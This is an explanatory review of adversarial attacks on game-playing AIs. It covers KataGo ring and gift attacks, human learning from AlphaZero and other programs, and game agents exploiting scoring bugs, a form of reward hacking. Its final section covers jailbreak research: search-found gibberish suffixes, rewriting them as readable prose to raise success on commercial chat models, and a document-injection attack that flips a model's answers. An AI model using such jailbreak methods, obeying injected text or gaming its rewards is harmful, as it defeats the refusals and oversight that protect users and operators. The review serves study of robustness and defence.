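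Both of these adversaries fail against deep search, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat. But their failures don't show that the program is safe at high visit counts. The original adversary also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly improved, and the ninth adversary wins at 65,536 visits although it never trained against more than 512.

The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defence. The researchers could train the victim to resist a known attack with little compute, but finding the next attack took much more. This limited how many kinds of ring the victim could train on.

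### A different kind of network

The remaining defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network used. All the programs known to fall for the ring attack appear to use convolutional networks, whose layers pass information only between nearby points, as in Wu's explanation of the miscounted liberties. A vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (*Beyond the Board*, 2024) hoped this would help a program handle rings too large for a convolutional network to take in at once.

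No strong transformer-based Go program of this kind existed, so the team trained one through self-play. They estimate that it is slightly superhuman at 65,536 visits. A slightly weaker version, searching on 64 parallel threads, won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening. KataGo once had the same weakness, which its developers corrected with hand-made positions.

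Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also repeated the cause test on this network. They built a position on a small 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning and White had a ring that was about to die. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate dropped to 1.7%. So the factor named in the recipe causes the same misjudgement in a very different network, although at 2,048 visits the transformer evaluated the original position correctly.

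The weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network, which is encouraging for the recipe but counts against Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

Adding transformer layers to a convolutional network may help it resist the attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a purely convolutional network with one that had transformer layers between its convolutional layers. The researchers started games from 24 positions in which the original adversary had already set up a ring, and played each position 30 times. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But they tested only the original adversary.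 KataGo's retrained networks had also resisted that adversary, and their remaining weakness showed up only when researchers trained a new one against them.

### Which attacks a person could carry out

Pelrine studied the new adversaries' game records, then tried to beat the defended programs himself. The team reports that he won with four of the attacks.

| Attack | Pelrine's result | Machine's win rate | The researchers' explanation |
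|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Beat the December 2023 network at 1 visit; several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed | 91% at 512 visits | The shapes are easy to build, but KataGo must search near them enough to want to play the gift and not enough to see the danger |
| Continuous | Beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 | Many steps have to fit together, and some may still be unknown |
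| Big | Beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt | 35% at 65,536 visits; against the May 2024 network, 75% at 4,096 and 56% at 65,536 | Making the ring bigger is a simple goal to aim for |
| Ring attack on the transformer | Beat it at 65,536 visits with 64 search threads; number of attempts not given | 78% at 65,536 visits | The easiest of the four; the outer groups had many liberties, so the program had to see the danger early |

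The machine's win rate is a poor guide to how easily a person can copy its attack. The gift adversary won nine games in ten at 512 visits, but Pelrine never won with its attack at that setting. He needed only three tries to win with the big attack at 4,096 visits, although the machine had developed that attack against a more heavily defended network.

The team reports no human win with the atari attack, the stall attack or any of the nine adversaries from the rounds of attack and defence, so nobody is known to have beaten the program that those nine rounds produced. Pelrine also played the big attack against the December 2023 network, to compare the difficulty with that of his earlier attempts, so the table contains no human win against the May 2024 network either.

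All four wins come from one strong amateur, who co-wrote the paper and analysed the adversaries' games for it. The team chose which attacks he tried and published one winning game for each. As with the original attack, he learned from game records rather than a written description.

The attempt counts can't be treated as win rates, because Pelrine was still learning and each count ends with his first win. The closest comparison between person and machine is at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, where Pelrine won one of three games with the big attack and the continuous adversary won 65% of its games. With only three games, Pelrine's true win rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

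The win against the transformer is the best evidence that the original method still works. Pelrine built a loosely surrounded inner group like those in some of the original adversary's wins, then gradually surrounded the ring while keeping plenty of liberties on his outer groups. However, the transformer had never trained on hand-made ring positions, so its only defence was its design.

### Why the gift attack resists people

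The gift attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids any move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position. The adversary prepares a spot next to one of its dead groups. KataGo plays there, offering two stones, and the adversary captures them. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but superko forbids it because the move would repeat an earlier position. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye, which brings its dead group back to life.

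Wu discussed the cause in the LessWrong comments on *Beyond the Board*. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule decides who wins. His best guess is that the network was trained on many ordinary games in which similar shapes do no harm, and hasn't learned the rare case in which the order of moves makes the rule matter. He also found the same misjudgement in older KataGo networks.

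People know what the trick looks like and have a plausible account of why it works on KataGo. Pelrine could also build the shapes without much trouble. In his win at 1 visit, described on the page *Positional adversarial training*, he prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift. He turned down one gift because KataGo could have replied with a threat elsewhere, which would have changed the board so that the recapture no longer repeated an earlier position. Two later gifts revived two of his groups, and KataGo resigned. He mainly struggled to keep the score close enough for a gift to decide the game. In some earlier attempts, he had received a gift and still lost.

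At 256 and 512 visits, he again set up the shapes and kept the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never offered a gift. The researchers hypothesize that the attack needs a balance that a person can't see. If KataGo has a more valuable move elsewhere, it will play that move instead of offering the gift. If it has no such move, neither does its opponent, so KataGo's search will predict that the opponent takes the two stones immediately, examine what follows and find the danger.

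To get the gift, an attacker therefore has to keep KataGo's estimates of move values across the whole board within a narrow range. The range narrows as KataGo searches more, because the danger is only two or three moves away. The gift adversary can run KataGo's network while it plans, which probably lets it balance these values much more precisely than Pelrine could. Even so, its win rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits.

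A ring attack doesn't need this balance. KataGo's fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so a player facing a deeper search can set a deeper trap in one part of the board. That would explain why Pelrine could use a ring at 4,096 visits but couldn't make the gift attack work at 256. The description of the gift attack includes the right shapes and apparently the right rule, but it leaves out the balance a person would need to strike against a searching program.

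### What the continuous attack may be missing

The continuous adversary nearly always builds the same shape inside its ring, which the researchers call a double cut. They suspect that retraining removed many of KataGo's weaknesses, so the adversary had to settle on a narrow attack that still worked consistently.

Pelrine learned to build this shape, which was hard in itself. He had to get KataGo to play on the sides early, surround his inner group, give its own ring an eye and then complete the double cut by attacking. In a number of games he managed all this, but KataGo still detected the danger in time.

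He eventually won by adding a tactic of his own. Part of KataGo's ring had a long tail, and he made a move that threatened to cut off the tail while also filling one of the ring's liberties. It looked like an ordinary attempt to capture some valuable stones. KataGo let the tail go, which was reasonable. It could still have saved the ring on its next turn by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. KataGo also gets the critical move wrong at 4,096 visits, so the researchers think people could make this tactic work against deeper search.

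But the continuous adversary doesn't seem to use this kind of double threat. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it may exploit subtle blind spots that are easier to find when an attacker can query the network. Or its strategy may have another component that they missed. Pelrine's method explains his own win better than it explains the adversary's. Both use the ring and the double cut, but Pelrine appears to have replaced a part of the adversary's strategy that he couldn't identify with a trick that a Go player would understand.

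A person who wins in the execution test has a description that works at least once, but it may not describe what the machine does. The researchers could check the part they did identify, the double cut, by editing it out of the machine's winning positions and seeing whether KataGo still misjudges them, but they report no such test.

### Why knowing the recipe did not fix the weakness

Tseng and colleagues write that people can easily tell novices how to defend against ring attacks. The defender needs to notice when their stones are forming a ring and capture the group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo still lost to attacks that used new rings after it had trained on many thousands of games that started from ring positions.

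Over nine rounds of attack and defence, a small change to the attack could be enough to beat a retrained program. One adversary made a small living group inside the ring, and the next made a very large group. Later ones added kos, which are spots where the players can keep recapturing single stones, and the ninth used a small diamond shape. The researchers think that a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The Go programs, however, had to learn the variations more or less separately.

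Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board* offer an explanation. Rings can differ in size, in whether they have an eye and how big it is, in whether the inner group is alive, and in how many liberties each of the surrounding groups has. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces many of them and rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over well enough. An adversary only needs to find one kind of ring that the network misjudges, and once it wins with that kind, it gains little by finding others.

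The developers understood how the attack worked, but they could only give KataGo examples of it. A person who hears "watch out for rings" already knows what a ring is and can recognise one of any shape. Training adjusts the network until it handles the examples, but this doesn't guarantee that it will handle rings of other shapes.

The passing trick was much easier to stop because the researchers could add a rule to the program about when to pass. To write a similar rule for rings, they would have to define when the inner group needs capturing, which requires the same judgement about liberties that KataGo gets wrong.

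The gift attack may be easier to fix than the ring, since the mistake involves one kind of shape and only two or three moves. Adding examples cut the known gift adversary's win rate to zero. But the ring defence looked just as successful in 2023, until Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues started the big adversary from one that already used rings, so they didn't test whether a new gift attack would work on the May 2024 network.

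The recipe helped defenders, but it was not enough to stop every attack. Wu and the online players used it to decide what kinds of position to add to the training data. Training on those positions stopped the attacks they came from and seems to have left later adversaries less to exploit. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find new attacks with fewer resources or get networks to generalise from fewer examples. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while someone is attacking it.

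### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the last and strongest of its size when the researchers tested it. They didn't attack a larger type of network that KataGo had just released, because their software would have needed extra work to run it.

KataGo has since moved well beyond both. According to KataGo's training site, a very strong large network joined self-play in April 2026, and a switch to transformer networks began in August. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models, whereas Tseng and colleagues had found theirs weaker than a convolutional network for the same computation.

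The site gives no results against ring attacks. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page about specially trained versions, says that training to fix blind spots continued through 2025. It also says that Go networks in general are still weak in situations with very large groups or capturing races, which ring attacks create.

Nobody appears to have published win rates for a newly trained adversary, or for a person, against these recent networks. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that switching to a transformer won't remove the weakness by itself. But that program was weaker and had never trained on hand-made ring positions, so we can't infer from its losses how often a person who knows the strategy would beat KataGo today.

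## What have people learned from machine play in other games?

Go appears to be the only game in which people have learned an exploit from a machine and then beaten strong programs with it. In other games, only parts of this have happened. Chess grandmasters have learned from a program, but they learned strong moves that don't depend on a particular opponent's weakness. Simulated robots have learned exploits that nobody has tried to copy. People have also beaten trained agents with simple tactics they found on their own.

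### Teaching chess grandmasters

The closest thing to a teaching experiment used AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program that became superhuman through self-play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, who all held or had held a world championship title.

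Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a network with a tree search, which compares the line of play it prefers with lines it judges to be worse. The researchers recorded the activity in one layer of the network at each step t of a preferred line (z⁺) and of a worse one (z⁻). They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each unit in the layer:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

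The product v · z is a weighted sum of the units' activity. If it stays higher all along the preferred line, v may represent something that AlphaZero's plan aims for. When the plan aims to prevent something, the inequality points the other way. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero, which keeps the concept simple. (A v made only of zeros satisfies the conditions as written, so the calculation also needs something to exclude it.)

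Most of the vectors found this way were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- **Teachability.** For each vector, they collected positions in which the same conditions held. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It had to learn more from these positions than from random ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
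- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

Each grandmaster then worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one.

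All four grandmasters improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. AlphaZero scores 100% by definition, because its own move counts as the right answer, so the gap between the grandmasters and AlphaZero shrank by about 29%.

However, Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. They made a comparison of this kind for the student network, but compared each grandmaster's score only with that player's earlier one. They acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and the player who started with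 0 out of 12 may have improved partly because the first score was unlucky.

The statistics are also weaker than they look. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error would have to be at least about 0.3 if each concept counted as one observation. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

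One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it seems to waste a move. AlphaZero can later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

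That explains one position, but the researchers say it isn't immediately clear what that position has in common with the others the concept covers. Their description of the concept is rough, and they warn that it may miss the concept's depth. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. As in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people seem to have used examples to learn something that nobody could fully put into words.

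Putting such ideas into words may get harder as programs improve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength.

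### What experts took from poker and Diplomacy programs

Experts in other games have changed how they play after facing a machine, although the evidence is their own recollections rather than experiments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these accounts.

In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, partly by making very large bets. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, recalled that it would sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held about $100. The professionals lost even though the team gave them a record each evening of every hand Libratus had held. Strong players had avoided very large bets because they associated them with weak players, who bet everything for no good reason, but such bets later became much more common in high-stakes poker. According to Brown, these bets work only in the right situations and with the right mix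 of strong and weak hands, so copying their size isn't enough.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, noticed that a program called Diplodocus would abandon its home territory to seize areas that were easier to defend. He began to do this more often, and says it helped him match the program's results for much of a tournament. But he still avoids its opening for Germany, which fails badly if France attacks. He suspects the opening would improve his average result, but he dislikes the risk of ruining a good game. So people may understand a machine's strategy and still use only part of it.

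### Robots that win by confusing their opponents

Gleave and colleagues trained simulated robots that learned true exploits, including the contorted blocker that never stands up. Their sumo exploit is easier to describe. A wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary couldn't lie on the ground. Instead, it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and in 88% of games one victim fell over trying to tackle it.

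"Kneel in the middle" is short enough for anyone to learn, and a programmer could try to write a controller that holds the pose. But the adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of their games, a smaller share than ordinary trained opponents won. The instruction doesn't explain why one wrestler loses to this trick so much more often than the others.

The researchers also measured how unusual the activity in the victims' networks was against each opponent. The adversaries produced the most unusual activity, which fits the idea that they win by confusing the victim. But unusual activity can't be the whole cause, because an opponent that moved at random produced activity almost as unusual and hardly ever won in sumo or the blocking game.

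The adversaries did much worse when the wrestlers had simple four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker has more ways to confuse a victim when it controls more of what the victim observes. The victim observed 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid adversary, but only 15 for a four-legged one. The extra freedom would also make the attacker's exploit harder for a person to copy.

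Retraining the runner seems to have removed a confusing exploit and left one with an obvious physical cause. When the researchers trained the runner against the contorted blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then trained new blockers against the improved runner. These won at least as often as the first blocker had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner.

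Nobody in the study tried to carry out any of these exploits by hand or to program them from a description.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an exploit that a person could copy more easily. The researchers trained robots alongside a simulated pedestrian who moved at random, then trained new pedestrians to disrupt the robots. Neither the robot nor the pedestrian could cross the road, so the pedestrian could affect the robot only by being seen. In one typical failure, the pedestrian loitered near a corner and the robot froze. A person could easily stand there too, but the pedestrians were all simulated, so whether a real person could freeze the robot remains untested.

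In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used an automated search to find positions in which TiZero, a trained football-playing agent, performs badly. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball was, and for each area kept the positions where TiZero did worst compared with other trained agents. One kind of failure involves being offside, which any football fan can recognise. A familiar name like this could help people predict failures, but an opponent couldn't learn from the name how to cause them.

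### Tactics that people found themselves

People sometimes find exploits without studying a machine's attack. *FightLadder* (2024) introduced a platform for training agents on fighting games such as *Street Fighter*. Agents trained on it defended against human players' ordinary attacks. But Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that people could beat them "rather consistently" by staying defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

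The game runs in real time, so the players had no time to work out each move, but the tactic is simple enough to use anyway. Ding doesn't report the number of players, games or wins, so we can't compare their success with a machine's. The agents were also far from superhuman. The game's built-in opponents could beat most of them, and a good player might have won without an exploit.

Machines also beat these agents easily. Ding froze the best agent from each training method and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponents' average win rates ranged from 88% to 100%. The thesis doesn't describe how they won, so it's unclear whether they used the same low kicks. Comparing their play with the human tactic would show whether they had found something people could already describe.

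### Bugs in the games themselves

Game-playing agents also find bugs and loopholes. Most of these are flaws in scoring rules or software written by people, not in another AI system. They are still useful for comparison because people can read the faulty code. The table lists cases from Dharna and colleagues.

| Game | What the agent did | What a person would gain by copying it |
|---|---|---|
| *CoastRunners*, a boat race | Circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared; scored 20% more than human players on average | A high score without finishing the race |
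| Hide-and-seek in a physics simulator | Rode on top of boxes to get into shelters, and pushed ramps out through the walls | A win, but only in the researchers' simulator |
| *StarCraft II* battles | Let enemies recover their shields so that it could damage them again; in other runs, left the battle area so that the game's own AI took over | Nothing; ordinary players don't receive the training reward or use the training software |
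| *Minecraft* | Clicked on a recipe and closed the inventory at the right moment, so that an item appeared without being made | An item that can't be used |
| *NetHack*, a dungeon game | Ate a yellow mould and hallucinated until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the character it had to find | Nothing; the real Oracle is still several levels down |
| A neural network's imitation of *Doom* | Moved in ways that stopped monsters from forming fireballs | Nothing in the real game |

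None of these accounts mentions a person later reproducing the bug, and most players would have little reason to. But people could probably reproduce several of the bugs from the descriptions. In *NetHack*, the agent seemed to reach the Oracle in 40% of its attempts, and a player could follow the same steps without special skill. In *Minecraft*, the agent used a keyboard and mouse, so a person could copy its clicks exactly.

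The developers also had good evidence of the causes, since they could change the rules and see what happened. The *StarCraft II* researchers dealt with the second trick by changing what happens at the edge of the battle area. In *Pokémon Red*, an agent rewarded for seeing new images stayed in the first town to watch the animated water and flowers. After its developer, Whidden, raised the threshold for what counted as new, the animations stopped earning repeated rewards and the agent explored the rest of the map.

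The *Doom* case differs because the agent trained inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game. The agent could use the network's internal state, which a human player never sees. The researchers knew the agent had found situations the network predicted wrongly, but the account doesn't describe which movements put out the fireballs. As with KataGo, the fault was in what a network had learned, so there was no faulty line of code to read.

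### What makes a game exploit teachable

These cases are too few and too different to establish a general rule. They suggest that an exploit is easier to teach when the game is slow, when people can see the pattern it depends on, and when small mistakes don't ruin it.

Slow games such as chess, Go and Diplomacy give people time to compare a position with what they have learned, whereas a robot's body changes many times a second. But the low kicks worked in *Street Fighter*, which is fast, so slow play doesn't seem to be essential if the tactic is simple. Slow play isn't sufficient either. Go is slow, but Pelrine couldn't make the gift attack work against KataGo when it searched more deeply.

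People can look for a visible pattern, such as a ring of stones or a pedestrian at a corner, and recognise it in new situations. The contorted blocker is also visible, but nobody knows which features of its posture matter. The chess study suggests that a pattern doesn't need a name, because the grandmasters improved without one. However, they already had exceptional knowledge of chess to help them learn from examples.

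Whether people can use an exploit may depend most on how well it tolerates small mistakes. In Go, a player can still capture a ring with a loose wall, but the gift attack seems to need a balance that people can't judge. The contortions may need similar precision, but nobody has measured how far a joint can move before they stop working against the runner.

Researchers could test these ideas separately. They could slow *Street Fighter* down and see whether people get better at copying a machine's attack. They could also add small random errors to an adversary's movements and measure how quickly its win rate falls. An exploit that still works despite those errors would be a better one to teach people.

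## Can a jailbreak found by search be put into words?

Researchers can often rewrite a gibberish jailbreak as ordinary prose, and the prose sometimes works better than the original. But the prose may be a new attack rather than a description of the old one. Most of the evidence comes from language models released in 2023 and 2024, which are several generations behind today's.

### How search produces gibberish

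A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make an optimised suffix, a search program starts with a harmful request followed by filler text. It changes tokens in the filler and measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a compliant phrase, usually one starting with "Sure". It keeps the changes that raise this likelihood and repeats the process. The best-known gradient-based method is GCG.

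The result is usually gibberish because readable strings are rare. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, including punctuation, program code and pieces of foreign words. That allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. If many kinds of string can produce the opening, a search is far more likely to find gibberish than a readable string.

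An attacker who wants readable text has to build readability into the search. To meet their readability constraint, Basani and Zhang's program, GASP, first trains a language model on readable suffixes written by another language model, then searches only among the trained model's outputs. This keeps the text fluent but also close to the training suffixes, which Basani and Zhang describe as capturing common jailbreak patterns. A suffix found this way may be easy to describe only because it repeats something people already knew.

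### Why a compliant opening isn't enough

Search programs target the opening of the model's answer because they can measure it without having the model write a whole answer each time. But the attacker wants a harmful answer, and a compliant opening doesn't guarantee one. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 2 begins with "Sure" and refuses in the same sentence.

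The search method RAILS starts from random text and changes it at random. In its simplest form, it submits the string with the best score for producing the target opening. This succeeded on 42% of test requests on Llama 2, about the same as GCG's 45%. The full version keeps strings from throughout the search, checks which ones draw harmful answers from the model, and submits several of those. It succeeded on 80% of requests, and on 78% when it could submit only one string per request.

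So the string that best produces the opening is often not the best jailbreak. An explanation of a suffix has to account for the whole answer, because a feature of the string might make the model's answer begin with "Sure" without making the model more likely to comply with the request.

### Can gibberish carry meaning?

Some gibberish is meaningful to a language model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless text in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of an ordinary sentence, added symbols, and then searched for changes that made models more likely to translate the result back into the original sentence. The finished strings look like noise, with fragments of the original words scattered through them.

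The researchers gave these strings to models as background information and asked questions about them in plain English. Some questions were about invented people and things, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple maths problems. The table shows the average share of correct answers for five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.

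| Background text | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Gibberish from the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with symbols | 54% | 27% |

The shuffled version shows how well a model can do from keywords alone. The optimised gibberish did much better, so the search had added information that several different models could use. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for whole prompts. Unintelligible replacements made models behave in much the same way as the ordinary prompts did, and they also transferred between models.

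In both studies, however, the researchers chose a text for the search to reproduce. A jailbreak search has no such text and rewards only the compliant opening. Although these experiments show that gibberish can carry a message, a suffix that breaks a model's refusals doesn't have to contain one.

### Reading a suffix through its paraphrase

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) looked for messages in actual jailbreaks. They asked Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, to paraphrase prompts ending in suffixes that GCG had found. One suffix contained fragments of words to do with laughter and mathematics, which Vicuna paraphrased as a request for a humorous explanation using mathematical ideas. When Vicuna answered the original prompt with the gibberish suffix, it also offered a humorous explanation with equations.

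To find out whether this was a coincidence, the researchers tested online workers. Each worker saw one of the model's replies and two rewritten prompts, which came from the same harmful request with different suffixes, and had to say which prompt had produced the reply. Workers were right 74% of the time with paraphrases, 68% with summaries and 62% with versions that only corrected the spelling, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

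The words in a suffix therefore affect what the model writes. But the workers matched themes, and a theme may be unrelated to why the model complied. One group of tokens in a suffix could add humour to the reply while another group gets past the refusal.

The same paper contains evidence that the paraphrases miss something important. Rewording a prompt is also a defence against jailbreaks, and Ji and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful requests. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt before it reached the victim model, the suffixes' success rate fell from 100% to 20% on Vicuna and from 92% to 10% on Llama 2. In one published example, GPT-3.5 had dropped the suffix, which would explain the failure but is little evidence about the suffix's meaning. The researchers also tested a defence in which the victim model itself paraphrased the prompt ten times and refused if most versions led to a refusal.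 The suffixes then worked on 12% of requests for Vicuna and none for Llama 2.

At least one of Vicuna's own paraphrases kept the request for an odd format and a humorous tone, and Vicuna still refused. If such requests made the suffixes work, far more of the attacks should have still succeeded after the suffixes were put into clear English.

### Translating gibberish into working attacks

A different kind of rewriting made the attacks stronger. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model interpret each part of a garbled prompt's suffix, then use those interpretations to write a new prompt in ordinary prose. This method left the search unchanged, whereas earlier researchers had made readable jailbreaks by adding a readability score to the search, which takes careful tuning.

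The researchers tried five rewriting models: two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Vicuna-13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. With Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter, the attack's success rate was 45.5 percentage points higher than with the garbled prompts.

The rewritten prompts also looked far more natural, as measured by their perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is

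perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The garbled prompts averaged about 2,000 and the rewritten ones about 14.

A later version of the method joined two suffixes and reworded the harmful request before translating it. With up to ten tries per request, it succeeded on an average of 81.8% of requests across seven commercial models, including two from the Claude 3 family. Garbled prompts averaged 42.6% with ten tries. These are all old models, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's models would respond.

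### Did the model decode the suffix or invent a new attack?

The rewriting model received the suffix along with instructions that included the harmful request, the desired opening, a statement that the suffix worked, and encouragement to use its imagination. With all this information, a model could write a good jailbreak around almost any odd collection of words.

One of the paper's own results supports this suspicion. The same model reworded the harmful request without seeing any suffix, so it had nothing to decode. Adding this step raised the average success rate from 68.3% to 81.8% of requests. Some of that gain may come from more varied attempts, but interpreting the suffix added only 5 points. The main results don't include the success rate of the reworded requests by themselves, which would have been a useful baseline.

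Most of the attacks stopped working when Ji and colleagues' models had only to reword the prompt, but attacks got stronger in *Deciphering the Chaos*, where the model had to write a jailbreak. This too is what we would expect if much of the added strength came from the rewriting, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different suffixes and victim models.

Some evidence also supports decoding. Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate 25 suffixes and tried the results on GPT-4o mini. They succeeded on 25.5% to 65.5% of requests depending on the suffix, so the suffix affected what the rewriting model wrote. But different sets of random words might also lead to better or worse attacks.

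The researchers also came close to an execution test. They took several rules about the reply's tone and style from one translation and added them to an existing hand-designed prompt. They believed nobody had used these rules in jailbreaks before. The prompt's success rate rose from 60.5% to 73.5% of requests on GPT-4 Turbo, and from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers had taken something from a gibberish string, put it into words and used it in a different attack. However, the prompt was already strong, and they didn't test whether arbitrary style rules might have helped too.

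A simple control would show whether the rewriting model is decoding the suffix or inventing its own attack. The model would get the same request, the same desired opening and the same assurance that the suffix works, but the suffix would be a shuffled copy or a string of random tokens. Each version would get the same number of tries. If random strings led to attacks as good as those from real suffixes, the model would be inventing them. If real and shuffled suffixes did equally well and both beat random ones, the model would be using the words but not their order. The experiments in the main text of *Deciphering the Chaos* don't include this control, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run it on translated jailbreaks. Duan and colleagues used shuffled text for the same purpose, but with harmless sentences.

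Even a readable sentence made directly from a suffix may not explain why the attack works. In *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context*, Das, Raff and Gaur (2024) had GPT-3.5 turn a suffix for Llama 2 into a grammatical English sentence with no obvious connection to the harmful request. They placed the sentence between the request and the plot summary of a crime film, and they warn that changing any word of it makes it ineffective.

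If so, the sentence works as a fixed string that happens to be in English. But Das and colleagues also had GPT-4 paraphrase their complete prompts, and at least 22 of the paraphrases drew answers with the highest harmfulness score. This is hard to reconcile with the warning unless the film plot accounts for much of the prompts' success. Das and colleagues report no test of the film plot without the sentence.

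### Readable words that act as a fixed pattern

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) shows how to check whether a model is responding to the meaning of a suffix. It describes an attack on Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about documents by giving a probability to each permitted answer. Jev writes no text, so the attack isn't a jailbreak. The aim was to change a correct "yes" to "no" by adding a few words to the document, without mentioning the subject of the question.

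Direct commands to give the wrong answer never worked in 10,240 tests. A search then found one suffix for each of nine sets of documents. These suffixes are mostly ordinary English words, and a reader might guess that they persuade or instruct the model. The researchers tested that guess by editing the suffixes and trying them on 264 documents that the search had not used.

| Change to the suffix | Share of documents whose answer flipped |
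|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Replace the word for the wrong answer with its opposite | 3% |
| Delete the word "question" | 4% |
| Delete the word for the wrong answer | 0% |
| Shuffle the tokens | 0% |

The word "question" isn't a request, so deleting it should hardly affect an instruction. Liu and colleagues also told Jev, in the trusted part of its input, to ignore any instructions inside the document. The number of flipped answers rose from 122 to 155. They think this happened because the warning contained some of the words that the suffixes depend on.

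They conclude that the suffixes work as patterns of particular words in a particular order. Jev is a different kind of system from a chat model, so jailbreaks may not work this way. But the edits are easy to make, and they would show when an explanation sounds right only because the suffix contains familiar words.

After 16 searches, Liu and colleagues noticed that several had produced a question about the wrong answer, so they wrote a new starting text in that form. All three searches that began from it succeeded, compared with one of eight that began from a plain command. Without further search, however, the new text flipped only 2 of 30 emails and none of the 264 documents. The researchers had found a better starting point, but they still needed a search to find an attack that worked reliably.

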